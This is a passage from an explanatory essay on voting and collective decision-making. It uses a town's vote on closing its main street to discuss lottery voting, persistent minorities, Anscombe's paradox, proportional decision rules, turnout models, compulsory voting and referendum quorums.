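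Irreversible choices cause a different problem. If the council demolishes the old market hall, the residents who wanted to keep it cannot win it back in a later draw. If the council holds a draw every year and 10 per cent of residents always vote for demolition, the hall has about a 48 per cent chance (0.9⁷) of surviving seven draws. Saunders proposes a protected period after each decision, with residents choosing its length in a separate vote held at the same time. This would stop the losers from trying again the next day, but it would only delay the demolition, since its supporters need to win only once.

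Heitzig and Simmons (2020) make a similar distinction in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, using the example of newlyweds. Few people would let a coin decide which of the two should rule the household for good. Tossing coins over many everyday decisions would be better, because each matters less and the luck evens out. Closing the main street falls in between, because the council could reopen it, but a shop that had gone bankrupt in the meantime might not return.

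### Choosing representatives by lottery

In *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (1984), the legal scholar Akhil Reed Amar proposes choosing each district's legislator by drawing one ballot. The legislators would then decide on bills by majority rule. Amar limits the lottery to elections because the losers of a lottery on a bill would be tempted to resubmit it the next day. Banning resubmission would be foolish when circumstances change, and difficult because the losers could amend the bill slightly and call it new. Elections avoid this problem because they are held at fixed intervals.

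Amar was chiefly concerned with minorities spread thinly across many districts. If every ward in a town splits 60 to 40, ordinary elections give the larger side every seat on the council. With a lottery in each ward, the smaller side wins 40% of the seats on average, and redrawing the boundaries cannot change that average as long as the wards stay equal in size. Amar would not choose a governor this way, because an eccentric governor could paralyse a state, while one eccentric among fifty legislators can do little harm.

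Filling the seats by lottery gives the forty a voice in the debate, but little chance of winning a vote on the street if members divide as the town does. In a council of ten, supporters of closing would have a majority 63 per cent of the time and opponents 17 per cent, with a tie otherwise. In an assembly of 101, supporters would have a majority about 98 per cent of the time. A larger assembly mirrors the town more faithfully, so the town's majority is more likely to prevail in it. Amar hoped that minority legislators would influence their colleagues in person, but no lottery can guarantee that they will.

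### Using a lottery to encourage compromise

A lottery can also be useful when both sides would rather avoid it. In *Some chance for consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2010) propose that each voter fill in two ballots, one naming a possible consensus option and one naming a favourite. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise, the winner is the option named on a randomly drawn favourite ballot.

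Suppose the council can close the street at weekends only, which would benefit each supporter of closing by 0.7 units and harm each opponent by 1 unit.

| Result | Each supporter | Each opponent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 | −3 | −60 |
| Open | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed at weekends | 0.7 | −1 | 2 |
| Lottery between closed and open (expected) | 0.6 | −1.8 | −36 |

If the council held a majority vote whenever talks failed, the supporters would let the talks fail, because the vote would give them 1 unit instead of 0.7. If the street stayed open whenever talks failed, the opponents would block any agreement. With the lottery as the fallback, residents on both sides do better by naming the weekend closure.

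If there are only two options and each has at least one supporter, no result is better than the lottery for everybody, because each person prefers the lottery to a sure win for the other side. To be better for everybody, the third option must give each supporter more than 0.6 units and take less than 1.8 from each opponent.

An option can pass that test and still be bad. A plan that raised each supporter's welfare by 0.9 and lowered each opponent's by 1.7 would reduce total welfare by 14 units, yet all hundred residents would prefer it to the lottery. The opponents would agree because they expected the lottery to be worse for them. Unanimity under this procedure therefore shows only that everyone prefers the plan to the lottery, not that everyone gains from it.

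One stubborn resident could also force a random draw by refusing to name the consensus option. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino therefore designed MaxParC, which allows partial agreement, in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (2024). Voters rate each option from 0 to 100, and a rating of 10 means "I approve of this if fewer than 10 per cent of voters do not". An official then draws a ballot, and the winner is the most widely approved of the options that its voter approves. Suppose 95 residents rate the weekend closure at 10, and five opponents rate it at 0. The 95 approve of it, because only 5 per cent do not, and it wins with 95 per cent probability. The five keep a 5 per cent chance of an open street. If the 95 had rated it at 5 or less, they would not have approved of it, and the town would be back to the 60–40 lottery.

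Heitzig and colleagues compared MaxParC with other methods in almost three million simulated decisions. On a scale from 0 for a voter's least preferred option to 100 for the favourite, average satisfaction was about 67 under the usual plurality vote, 61 under MaxParC and 57 under plain lottery voting. Under MaxParC, the winner was certain in only about 19 per cent of the simulations and depended partly on chance in the rest.

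They also ran an experiment in which 616 people, in groups of five, voted on how to divide money. After trying both methods, 32 per cent chose MaxParC over plurality voting, whereas self-interest alone would have led 44.8 per cent to choose it. People were more likely to choose plurality voting if they found MaxParC difficult or if their interests usually matched the majority's.

Real voters may be less willing still. *A deterministic electoral system satisfying Arrow's four conditions* (2025) reports an impression, from personal experience, that most people strongly dislike drawing a ballot because they cannot check that the draw was honest and do not want minorities to win. A town could address the first worry by drawing the ballot in public. The second is harder, because the sixty already have the votes to close the street and would have to agree to risk that result.

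## Sharing a run of decisions between majority and minority

A lottery gives the forty opponents of closing the main street a chance of winning one vote. If the same people keep losing, the council can also consider many decisions together and guarantee that the minority wins some of them.

Suppose the town faces ten yes-or-no decisions over several years, and the same sixty residents disagree with the same forty on all of them. Each member of the majority gains 1 unit of welfare whenever the majority wins. Each member of the minority gains 3 units from winning each of four decisions, including the ones on the street and the hospital bus, and 1 unit from winning each of the other six. Nobody gains from a decision they lose.

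| Result | Each majority member | Each minority member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority wins all ten | 10 | 0 | 600 |
| Minority wins the four that matter most to it | 6 | 12 | 840 |
| Minority wins four of the other six | 6 | 4 | 520 |
| Lottery voting each time (expected) | 6 | 7.2 | 648 |

Winning the vote on the street is worth 120 units to the forty and 60 to the sixty, so the town gains when the forty win it. The forty would gain only 40 units from winning any of the other six decisions, so the town loses if they win those instead. If every decision were worth 1 unit to everybody, any four wins for the minority would lower the total from 600 to 520. The council would then need a reason other than total welfare to share decisions, as in Saunders's example of five people who always outvote three.

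A councillor with the deciding vote could achieve the best of these results by siding with the minority of forty on four of the ten decisions. Her congruence would fall from 100 per cent to 60, but she would side with each constituent at least four times.

### Whether always losing is a wrong in itself

The forty are a persistent minority, a group that loses the vote on most or all of the decisions that matter to it. In *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, Ingham and Kolodny (2023) imagine an extreme case. A place has 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters, all with equal votes. It regularly holds a referendum on white supremacy, in which every white voter always votes yes and every black voter always votes no.

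Several theorists think that such a minority has a complaint beyond its separate losses. Su (2019), in *How to Justify Democracy to the “Constant Losers”*, cites the legal scholar Lani Guinier, who holds that fair democratic play must reward the winners and still be acceptable to the losers. People who can predict every defeat have little reason to accept it. Su also describes Thomas Christiano's view that permanent losers become alienated from their society because they cannot correct its biases against them or see themselves as equal members. Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, holds that a society must treat people as equals in a way that each of them can see. After losing all ten decisions, the forty can see that they have equal votes but have little sign that anyone gives their interests equal weight.

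A majoritarian can reply that people are owed only an equal vote. The essay *A Place at the Table, or the Whole Damn Dining Room?* (2018) denies that anyone is entitled to a fixed share of decisions. It argues that giving each group such a share would really make the country a loose association of separate countries, and that anyone serious about democracy must be prepared to lose. But accepting some losses is different from accepting a loss every time. Other majoritarians say that permanent losers are unlucky rather than less powerful, since their votes count the same as anyone else's.

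The political theorist Arash Abizadeh rejects the appeal to luck. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), he argues that the majoritarian view overlooks "the power of numbers". A member of a persistent majority has many other people disposed to vote as he does on a wide range of issues, and Abizadeh counts this as power even if he does not control them. Equal votes can therefore leave people with unequal power, and institutions that depart from majority rule, such as federalism, can sometimes make a democracy more equal.

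Ingham and Kolodny doubt that individuals have this power. If one white voter had voted against white supremacy while everyone else voted as before, he would have lost, just as each black voter does. He would have won only if whatever changed his mind had also changed the minds of other white voters. Ingham and Kolodny compare him to a man who prays for rain only when the newspaper forecasts it. Rain usually follows his prayers, and the forecast is dry on days when he does not pray, but he has no power over the weather.

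They also describe five voters, one of whom is usually outnumbered four to one. Occasionally two of the others join her, and their side then needs all three votes to win. If this happens more than 3 times in 23, she has more power than some members of the usual majority, even by Abizadeh's own measure of how much each vote contributes to a win.

In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) argues that people can have power without doing anything to cause the result. He gives the example of a mafia godfather whose men carry out his wishes before he says a word. The godfather is certainly powerful, but his men are trying to please him, whereas the rest of the sixty would vote the same way if any one of them moved to another town.

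The forty may have a good complaint even if each of them has as much power as anyone else. Ingham and Kolodny suggest three other grounds: the minority's preferences go unsatisfied vote after vote, the policies may subordinate its members, and the minority as a group has less power even if no individual does. Sharing decisions would answer the complaint about preferences but not the one about subordination. If black voters decided their third of the referendums, white supremacy would still be in force after the other two-thirds.

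Su thinks the main problem is that nobody seems to listen to persistent minorities, and would require the majority to justify its choices in public. This could help the forty if some of the sixty are open to persuasion. On the main street, where the two sides' interests conflict, the forty might still lose all ten votes even if they got a full explanation each time.

Some theorists have doubted that persistent minorities exist. Hobbs (2017), in *Democratic Theory and Constitutional Design*, describes Robert Dahl's argument that majorities in a large and varied society are unstable, which resembles McGann's point about shifting coalitions. Hobbs accepts this for interest groups, which people join and leave, but not for marginalised groups based on ancestry or culture. His main example is the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples of Australia. They sometimes win. The Native Title Act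 of 1993 gave them a way to protect their rights over traditional land, but a political backlash followed.

### Siding with the majority and failing most people

When the same people are always in the majority, following it serves most of them every time. When opinions are more mixed, a council can side with the majority on every issue and still leave most people on the losing side of most issues. This is Anscombe's paradox, named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, illustrate it with five voters and three issues:

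| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issues won under majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | 1 |
| B | no | yes | no | 1 |
| C | no | no | yes | 1 |
| D | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| E | yes | yes | yes | 3 |

Each issue passes by three votes to two, but A, B and C each lose on two issues out of three. If the council voted on the three results as a single package, A, B and C would defeat it by three votes to two. They would prefer the opposite package, which takes the minority's side on every issue.

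Majority rule still matches nine of the fifteen individual opinions, while the opposite package matches six. But D and E hold six of the nine opinions that majority rule matches. A representative who voted yes on all three issues would have perfect congruence, yet three of her five constituents would disagree with most of her votes.

Fritsch (2022) points out in *The Price of Majority Support* that elections can have the same problem. Suppose people vote for whichever of two parties they agree with on more issues. A party that takes the majority's side on every issue can then lose to a party that takes the minority's side on every issue.

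The paradox cannot occur if the majorities average at least three-quarters of the voters, and in the table they average 60 per cent. The town's ten decisions also split 60 to 40, but the same majority wins every time and would approve the results as a package. Requiring majority support for a whole package therefore does not help a persistent minority.

### How much a package must give up

A council could avoid Anscombe's paradox by reversing some of the majority's decisions until the package has enough support. In the five-voter example, reversing issue 3 is enough. The package then satisfies A, B, D and E, who each win two of the three issues, but C wins none and is worse off than before.

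Fritsch calculated how many majority decisions a package may have to give up. A voter supports a package if she agrees with at least as many of its decisions as she disagrees with. For t issues, there is always a package that at least half the voters support and that follows the majority on at least (t + 1)/2 issues, rounded up. This means two issues out of three, or six out of ten. The case of three issues shows how the proof works:

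1. Call the majority's view "yes" on each issue. Consider the package with three yeses and the three packages with two yeses and one no.
2. Score 3 points for every voter who supports the package with three yeses, and 1 point for every voter who supports each of the others.
3. A voter with no yes opinions supports none of these packages and adds 0 points. Going through the other cases shows that a voter with one yes opinion adds 2 points, one with two adds 4, and one with three adds 6. The total score is therefore twice the number of yes opinions.
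4. If there are n voters, they hold 3n opinions, at least half of them yes. The total score is therefore at least 3n.
5. If fewer than half the voters supported each package, the score would be less than (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) × n/2, which is also 3n. This contradicts step 4, so at least half the voters must support one of the packages.

No better guarantee is possible. Suppose that nine of 19 voters hold the majority view on all ten issues, and that each of the other ten holds it on only one issue, different for each voter. If a package follows the majority on seven issues, each of those ten voters agrees with at most four of its decisions, so all ten reject it and it fails. If it follows the majority on six, six of the ten agree with half of its decisions and accept it. With the other nine voters, it has 15 supporters and passes.

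Counting issues in this way treats a 51–49 majority like a 90–10 one. Fritsch therefore also counts how many individual opinions match the package. In an example with nine voters and seven issues, the majority's package matches 39 opinions but has only four supporters. Reversing two decisions lowers the matches to 37 but raises the supporters to eight. With three issues, there is always a package with majority support that keeps at least five-sixths of the possible matches. With very many issues, the guaranteed share is at most about 0.79, and nobody has found its exact value.

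All these figures treat the issues as equally important. If voters agree on which issues matter more, a package with majority support can still follow the majority on issues that carry more than half the total importance. But Baharav and colleagues found that this is no longer guaranteed if voters hold even two different views of which issues matter more. In the worst cases, every package with majority support departs from the majority on almost everything.

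### Rules that give a minority its share

A council can ask what each group should get instead of what most people would approve. Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro (2024) start from this ideal in *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions*: a like-minded group should decide a share of the issues equal to its share of the voters. By that standard, the forty in the town should decide four of the ten issues.

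The simplest method is to take turns. If the council fixes the turns by date, the minority may get four decisions that matter little to it, and the town's total welfare falls to 520. If the council instead lists all ten decisions in advance, each side can use its turn to choose one and settle it. The majority could still choose badly for the town. If the sides alternate for the first four turns and the majority starts by taking two of the decisions that matter most to the forty, the minority gets the other two and two ordinary ones, and total welfare is 680.

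Another approach is to choose the package that gives the largest product when everyone's satisfactions are multiplied together. Conitzer, Freeman and Shah studied this rule for public decisions in 2017. If satisfaction is the number of decisions a person wins, and the minority wins k of the ten, the product is

(10 − k)⁶⁰ × k⁴⁰.

Under majority rule, k is zero, so the product is also zero. The product is largest at k = 4, where it is about 9.6 times its value at k = 3 and 7.5 times its value at k = 5.

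The rule also works if satisfaction is measured in units of welfare, in which case it gives the forty the four decisions that matter most to them. It avoids Arrow's objection to comparing welfare between people, because the council only has to know how much each decision matters to a person relative to the other decisions. Tripling every number for one resident would triple every package's product, so the same package would win. But the rule can give very small groups too much. If one resident disagreed with the other 99 on all ten decisions, she would get one of the ten, because the product would be zero if she lost every time.

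Equal voting budgets avoid that excess. Skowron and Górecki studied proportional rules of this kind in 2022. In a version that allows some decisions to matter more than others, the town would proceed like this:

1. Each resident gets 10 tokens, and settling any decision costs 100.
2. Residents who want the same answer share the price equally. A decision costs each of the forty 2.5 tokens, or each of the sixty about 1.67.
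3. The council first settles the decision that costs its buyers the fewest tokens per unit of welfare. On the street, the forty pay 0.83 tokens for each unit and the sixty would pay 1.67, so the forty buy it.
4. The forty buy their other three important decisions in the same way, which uses up all their tokens. The sixty spend theirs on the remaining six.

The total is 840, the same as when the council gives the forty their four most important decisions. The forty cannot gain a fifth decision by exaggerating, because they have tokens for only four. If they claimed that all ten decisions mattered equally, they might get four that matter less to them. A lone dissenter with 10 tokens would not have enough to win any decision by herself.

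When a group agrees on only some issues, its share can be defined in two ways. Suppose the forty agree on only four of the ten decisions. One standard entitles them to 40 per cent of those four, rounded down to one decision. A stronger standard, which Chingoma and colleagues call cohesiveness, requires that at least one of the forty agree with at least four of the ten results. Neither standard guarantees that every member will be satisfied.

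Storable votes, a scheme developed by the economist Alessandra Casella, let people save their votes for later decisions that matter more to them. Unlike in quadratic voting, a second vote on the same issue uses no more of a voter's budget than the first. Suppose each resident gets ten votes for the ten decisions. If the sixty cast one vote each time and the forty save all theirs and split them evenly among their four important decisions, the forty win each of those by 100 votes to 60.

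This result is not guaranteed. The forty need only 80 votes to beat the majority's 60, so they could win five decisions by casting two votes each on every one. But if the sixty guessed which four decisions the forty were saving for, they could cast 101 votes on each, have 196 left for the other six, and win all ten. Storable votes therefore help a minority most when the majority cannot predict where the minority will use its votes or wants to save its own for other issues.

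Voters can also misjudge how to use their votes. In Casella and Sanchez's California experiment, participants put all their weight on one proposition too often. Residents might similarly save too many votes for the street and have none left for the hospital bus.

### Where sharing decisions fails

A majority and a minority cannot take turns on a decision that a town makes only once. Even when there are more votes to come, a shopkeeper whose business closes after the second may have left town by the ninth, when her side gets its turn. The people whom MacIver's bill would kill could not benefit from any later vote. Minorities need separate protection from such decisions, because no number of wins on other issues would make up for them.

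Links between decisions can make it impossible to give each group its share. Suppose a town has one empty plot and must build either a library or a swimming pool on it. Half the residents want the library and not the pool, and the other half want the reverse. Formally these are two yes-or-no questions, so each half should decide one. But whichever building goes up, one half wins both questions and the other wins neither. In such cases, Chingoma and colleagues count a group's objection only if the group could change decisions within its own share and still leave a workable result. Here neither half can reverse one answer without reversing the other, so neither has a valid objection. The standard can therefore be met even though the losing half gets nothing.

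The shares also depend on who writes the list of decisions. If the sixty split each of the forty's four important questions into three smaller ones, the list grows from ten questions to eighteen. A 40 per cent share is then about seven, so the forty can win only seven of the twelve smaller questions they care about most. Keeping a question off the list works even better for the sixty. If the council never votes on ramps, for example, wheelchair users cannot use tokens or saved votes to get them.

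It is also unclear which groups deserve a share. Abizadeh restricts his argument to groups defined by social position, such as language, race or class. He thinks it would be absurd to compensate libertarians or Bolsheviks for always losing. Ingham and Kolodny reply that his reasoning applies to political groups like these too. If a million voters always follow the Bolshevik leaders and two million always oppose whatever the leaders want, a Bolshevik who changed her vote because the leaders had changed their minds would still lose.

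Voting budgets give every resident the same number of tokens, so the council does not have to classify residents, for instance by deciding whether the forty share a way of life or simply like to drive. But the tokens work equally well for passing an unjust policy. If ten residents wanted to ban newcomers from the library, their combined tokens would win them exactly one decision in ten, and the council could stop them only by keeping the ban off the list.

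## Turnout and the people who do not vote

Suppose the council holds a referendum on the main street and only 36 of the hundred residents vote. Twelve of the sixty who want to close it vote (20 per cent), compared with 24 of the forty who want it open (60 per cent). The result is 24 to 12 for keeping the street open, although most residents want it closed. The councillor with the deciding vote has to decide whether she represents the 36 who voted or all hundred residents.

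A councillor still represents the 64 people who did not vote, just as she has to consider the safety of children, who had no vote at all. There is a case for letting only the 36 votes settle the question, since the council invited every adult to vote. If she overrides the result because of what she thinks the absentees wanted, she is relying on a guess instead of the votes cast.

The answer also affects how well a councillor appears to represent the town. Matsusaka's method relies on referendum results, so a councillor who voted to keep the street open would have perfect congruence, even though sixty of her hundred constituents disagreed with her.

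### What an abstention may mean

In May's framework, every abstention counts as 0. The zero fits a resident who never visits the main street and doesn't care about it, but people also don't vote for other reasons. One resident would rather keep the street open but is content with whatever her neighbours decide. A newcomer thinks that people who have lived in the town longer know better how the traffic will move. A carer would have voted against the closure if she could have left the house. A foreign citizen who has run a café on the street for ten years would have voted if the rules had allowed it. Someone who wanted a weekend closure may abstain in protest because the ballot doesn't offer one.

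Only the resident who is content with either result has really consented to it. The carer and the café owner have not, and the protester has tried to refuse. A councillor who treats all the non-voters as agreeing with the majority, or all of them as opposing the change, is therefore wrong about some of them.

The time and effort of getting to the polls explain some abstentions but not all. In the 1994 Illinois elections, 3,106,566 of the state's 6,119,001 registered voters voted for governor, but only 2,144,200 voted on an amendment to the state constitution (Feddersen and Pesendorfer 1995, *The Swing Voter's Curse*). Nearly a million people who had already made the journey to vote for governor did not vote on the amendment. They cannot simply have tired of a long ballot, because Illinois prints constitutional proposals first.

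### Leaving the decision to people who know more

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's explanation is that a poorly informed person can do harm by voting, even when voting takes her no time or effort. In a small version of their example, set in the town, two residents both want the street closed if the bypass can carry the extra traffic, and open if it can't. One is a traffic engineer who knows whether it can. The other is a newcomer who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the bypass would jam.

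If the newcomer abstains, the engineer decides alone and is certain to be right. If she votes to keep the street open, her vote makes no difference when the engineer agrees with her. But there is a 10 per cent chance that the engineer will vote to close it, and the newcomer's vote then produces a tie. If a coin toss breaks the tie, the chance of a wrong decision rises from zero to 5 per cent. Although the newcomer has good reason to be confident, her vote can change the result only when she is mistaken, a problem known as the swing voter's curse.

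In the full model, some people always vote for one side, and nobody knows how many informed voters there are. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove that a large share of the uninformed may abstain, and that a large election will then almost always choose the same winner as a fully informed electorate would. Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, in *The Swing Voters Curse in the Laboratory*, tested the theory by varying the number of committed partisans and what participants believed beforehand. Participants behaved largely as the theory predicts, rather than voting for whichever option seemed better on their own information.

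This kind of abstention is a reason to trust the result only if the people who stay at home want the same things as the people who vote. The newcomer can leave the bypass decision to the engineer, but the pharmacist would be unwise to trust sixty people who gain from the closure with her livelihood, however much they know about traffic.

### The calculus of voting

Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that a person who cares only about results should vote if

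PB − C > 0,

where P is the chance that her vote changes the outcome, B is what she gains if her side wins, and C is what voting costs her in time and trouble. In a small town P can be substantial. If each of 100 other voters is equally likely to choose either side, they will tie about 8 per cent of the time. If each has a 60 per cent chance of voting to close the street, they will tie only about 1 per cent of the time.

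In large elections P, the chance of casting the decisive vote, is close to zero. Kaplow and Kominers (2020) collect several estimates for the United States in *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout*. The chance was about 1 in 15,000 in state legislative elections, 1 in 89,000 in elections for the House of Representatives and, on average, 1 in 60 million in the 2008 presidential election. A shopkeeper with £3,000 at stake in a state legislative election would value her vote at 20 pence. In the presidential election she would need £60 million at stake for her vote to be worth £1. On Downs's reasoning almost everyone should stay at home, yet millions of people vote.

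William Riker and Peter Ordeshook proposed a remedy in 1968. They added a term, D, for what a person gets from the act of voting itself, such as the satisfaction of having done her duty. She votes if

PB − C + D > 0.

When P is tiny, this amounts to voting if D is greater than C. Adding D explains why people vote, but it weakens the link between voting and stakes, because a person may have a strong sense of duty and hardly any stake in the main street.

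### When turnout follows stakes

If that link holds, low turnout can be a good thing. Krishna and Morgan (2012), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, begin with an electorate in which 51 per cent slightly prefer one candidate and 49 per cent strongly prefer the other. If everyone votes, the majority wins and total welfare is lower than it could have been. Krishna and Morgan show that the problem can disappear when voting is voluntary and costs something. In the town, the reasoning runs like this:

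1. A resident votes if the cost to her is less than PB, her stake multiplied by the chance that her vote changes the result.
2. Suppose the cost of voting varies evenly between people, from nothing up to some maximum, and in the same way on both sides. The share of each side that votes is then proportional to PB.
3. An opponent's stake is three times a supporter's. If P is the same for everybody, opponents turn out at three times the rate, for example 60 per cent against 20.
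4. The votes are then 24 to 12. This is the same ratio as the 120 units that the opponents would lose and the 60 that the supporters would gain.

In fact P differs slightly between the sides, because an extra vote is more likely to matter for the side that is behind. This encourages more supporters to vote and narrows the gap. In a large electorate with the same proportions, the opponents' lead would be about 1.6 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. But this effect cannot put the supporters ahead. If they were ahead, an opponent's vote would be more likely to matter than a supporter's. Since the opponents also have more at stake in total, they would cast more votes, which contradicts the assumption that the supporters were ahead.

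Krishna and Morgan prove that the side with more total welfare at stake becomes almost certain to win as the electorate grows. In a large electorate, a 10 per cent minority would almost certainly win if each of its members cared more than nine times as much as each member of the majority. The council would not have to measure anyone's losses or issue extra votes to shopkeepers. Chakravarty, Kaplan and Myles (2010), in *The Benefits of Costly Voting*, also find that a cost of voting can raise welfare when many voters have little at stake, because it keeps them at home.

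A supermajority rule gives the opponents' losses more weight than the supporters' gains. Krishna and Morgan show that if closing the street needed two-thirds of the votes, each unit of loss would count four times as much as a unit of gain. Half of this fourfold weighting would be there even if turnout didn't change, because the supporters need two votes for every vote against. The weight doubles again because each opponent has more reason to turn out when one vote against cancels two in favour.

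All this depends on the strong assumptions that people vote only to change the outcome, know how much they have at stake, and have preferences that don't depend on anyone else's. It also requires that voting be equally burdensome, on average, for both sides and for people with large and small stakes, and that some people can vote with almost no burden. In the published version, Krishna and Morgan (2015) allowed for much more uncertainty about the size of the electorate and found that the result needs further conditions, without which the side with less at stake can win.

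The assumption about the burden of voting is doubtful for the main street. Some of the forty opponents object to the closure because they cannot walk far, and getting to the polls is hard for them too. If voting were three times as burdensome for opponents as for supporters, both sides would turn out at 20 per cent, and the closure would pass by 12 votes to 8.

### People who vote from duty

The model also predicts that the share of people who vote shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, even though the number of voters keeps rising. In real elections, however, a large share of the electorate votes. Kaplow and Kominers conclude that most voters must have motives other than the hope of deciding the result, and that their votes far outnumber those of people who vote for that reason.

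Suppose a city has 60,000 supporters of a change and 40,000 opponents, and half of each side votes out of duty. Supporters then lead by 10,000 votes. An opponent with a lot to lose has almost no chance of overturning that lead, so her stake gives her almost no reason to vote. The majority wins, as it would if everyone voted.

Kaplow and Kominers therefore study elections in which people vote whenever D is greater than C. If duty and cost are both unrelated to which side a person is on, the voters mirror the population, however few of them there are. If duty or cost varies with people's preferences, the voters can differ from the population in any way. In a town that strongly favours closing the street, for example, the people who vote could strongly oppose it.

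High turnout therefore does not guarantee a representative result. If 18 of the 60 supporters and 12 of the 40 opponents vote, turnout is only 30 per cent, but the voters split 60 to 40, as the town does. If all 40 opponents and 38 supporters vote, turnout is 78 per cent and the smaller side wins. Kaplow and Kominers also describe cases in which turnout falls towards 50 per cent while the voters become more representative of the population. This happens when chance differences between people, such as a sick child or a nearby polling station, become a bigger influence on who votes than anything connected with their opinions.

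Stakes can still affect turnout if people with more to lose also feel a stronger duty to vote. Kaplow and Kominers accept that this would restore something like Krishna and Morgan's result. Some evidence points that way. *Asymmetric Partisan Voter Turnout Games* (2020) describes a theory in which people follow whatever rule about voting would do the most good if everyone followed it, and reports that a version for groups explained nearly half the variation in turnout in Texas referendums on alcohol sales. A group with a lot to lose has reason to adopt a demanding rule, such as voting even in the rain, and its members can follow it without expecting any one vote to decide the result. By contrast, Kaplow and Kominers cite field experiments in which leading people to expect a close result had essentially no effect on whether they voted.

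### Who stays at home

Income, age and education predict turnout well. Feddersen and Pesendorfer cite an analysis of 1972 American census data in which every four extra years of schooling raised a person's likelihood of voting by 4 to 13 percentage points. Arend Lijphart argues in *Unequal Participation*, his 1996 presidential address to the American Political Science Association, that low turnout is biased against poorer citizens and that unequal turnout means unequal influence.

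*Behind Trump's 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition* (Hartig, Keeter and colleagues, 2025) found that older, richer, white and more educated Americans still voted at higher rates in 2024. About 26 per cent of eligible citizens had no record of voting in 2020, 2022 or 2024. These nonvoters were disproportionately young and much less likely than frequent voters to have a degree.

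Older and richer people are unlikely to have more at stake in every election. A poor family may depend on a bus service or a housing benefit that a rich one never uses. The figures therefore make it unsafe to treat turnout as a measure of stakes, though they do not refute Krishna and Morgan's theorem, which is about what follows from its assumptions. Some people with little schooling may abstain to defer to better-educated voters, but those voters may have opposing interests, as when a tenant leaves a vote on rents to landlords.

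Persuading more people to vote does not necessarily correct the bias. One of three researchers who reassessed 24 get-out-the-vote experiments reports in the Qatar Tribune (2021) that the campaigns raised turnout but, on average, made participation more unequal. In many cases the larger group of voters was less representative than the smaller one.

### Making everyone vote

Australia has required its citizens to vote in federal elections since the 1920s, and several Latin American countries have similar laws. Lijphart favoured compulsory voting as a way to give poorer citizens their share of influence. Carey and Horiuchi tested his claim in Venezuela, one of the few countries to have abolished compulsory voting. They found that the change made incomes more unequal, which fits the idea that politicians do less for people who no longer vote.

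The evidence from Latin America is less encouraging. Panoramas' *Compulsory Voting and Income Inequality* points out that the region has long combined compulsory voting with some of the highest inequality in the world. Compulsory voting is evidently not enough to make a society equal, but these countries might have been more unequal without it. Venezuela can be compared before and after its compulsory voting rules changed, though other causes are harder to rule out with a single case.

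On the main street, compulsory voting would bring back the 60–40 vote, and the street would close at a net loss of 60 units. Compulsory voting stops wealth and spare time from determining who is counted, but it also removes any information turnout gave about how much voters had at stake. Which effect matters more depends on why people stayed home. If most of the 48 absent supporters hardly cared, forcing them to vote makes the decision worse. If they could not get to the polls because they worked long shifts, the voluntary vote had left out people with a real interest in the result.

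A milder remedy would be to hold the vote in two rounds. *Assessment Voting in Large Electorates* (2017) proposes a way to do this that combines features of compulsory and voluntary voting. In theory, the result almost always matches what most of the population wants, with about the same burden on voters as an ordinary voluntary vote. The town's majority would get its way, which would help the absent supporters but not the forty.

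### The non-voters of 2024

Surveys can show whether non-voters would have changed a particular result. After the American presidential election of November 2024, in which Donald Trump defeated Kamala Harris, Hartig and colleagues surveyed a standing panel of adults chosen to represent the country. People often claim to have voted when they haven't, so the researchers looked for each citizen surveyed in three commercial databases built from official turnout records, and matched 94 per cent of them. They counted anyone without a record of voting as a non-voter, whatever that person had said.

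Turnout in the 2024 US presidential election was 64 per cent. Among non-voters, 44 per cent said they would have chosen Trump and 40 per cent Harris. Four years earlier, non-voters had preferred Joe Biden to Trump by 46 per cent to 35. OPB's *Trump still would have won in 2024 even if everyone had voted* (2025) estimates that with full turnout Trump would have received 48 per cent and Harris 45, whereas the actual result was 49.7 to 48.2. Trump's estimated share combines 49.7 per cent of the 64 per cent who voted with 44 per cent of the 36 per cent who did not.

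A second survey, the Cooperative Election Study, produced almost the same result. According to Good Authority's *Trump also captured the support of those who stayed home* (2025), its non-voters preferred Trump by 44 per cent to 40, and full turnout would have widened his lead from 1.5 points to 2.6. But non-voters who had a preference for Congress chose Democrats over Republicans by 50 per cent to 48. Full turnout would have added nearly 5 points to the Democratic margin in Virginia's Senate race, though it would probably not have changed the winner of any Senate seat.

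These figures are less precise than a vote count. ABC 17 News reports a sample of 8,942 adults, including 7,100 voters matched to a record. That leaves at most 1,842 non-voters, so a four-point lead is about the size of the sampling error. People were also interviewed after the election, when some may have preferred to name the winner. For 2020, the two surveys put Biden's lead among non-voters at 11 points and 5 points.

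People may also quickly change opinions they have never had to act on. Good Authority notes that Trump's approval among 2024 non-voters had fallen by 13 points by August 2025. Still, the surveys do not support the idea that a silent majority of non-voters would have elected Harris. They also show that an electorate can be older, richer and better educated than the country and still choose the candidate the whole country would have.

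### Quorums

Some constitutions set a quorum, a minimum turnout below which the result does not count, to prevent a small number of voters from deciding the outcome. In Italy, a referendum to repeal a law is valid only if a majority of those entitled to vote take part.

A quorum can make abstaining the best tactic for opponents of a proposal. Suppose the town requires at least 50 of its 100 residents to vote. If 45 supporters and all 40 opponents vote, the street closes by 45 to 40. If the opponents all stay at home, turnout is only 45, so the vote is void and the street stays open.

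Under this rule, a vote against closing the street can cause it to close. With 45 votes for closing and four against, turnout is 49 and the street stays open. If a fifth opponent votes no, turnout reaches 50 and the street closes. This breaks May's condition of positive responsiveness, under which an extra vote against closing could never help to close the street. Opponents who stay home to keep turnout low also weaken the secret ballot, because neighbours can assume that anyone at the polling station is a supporter.

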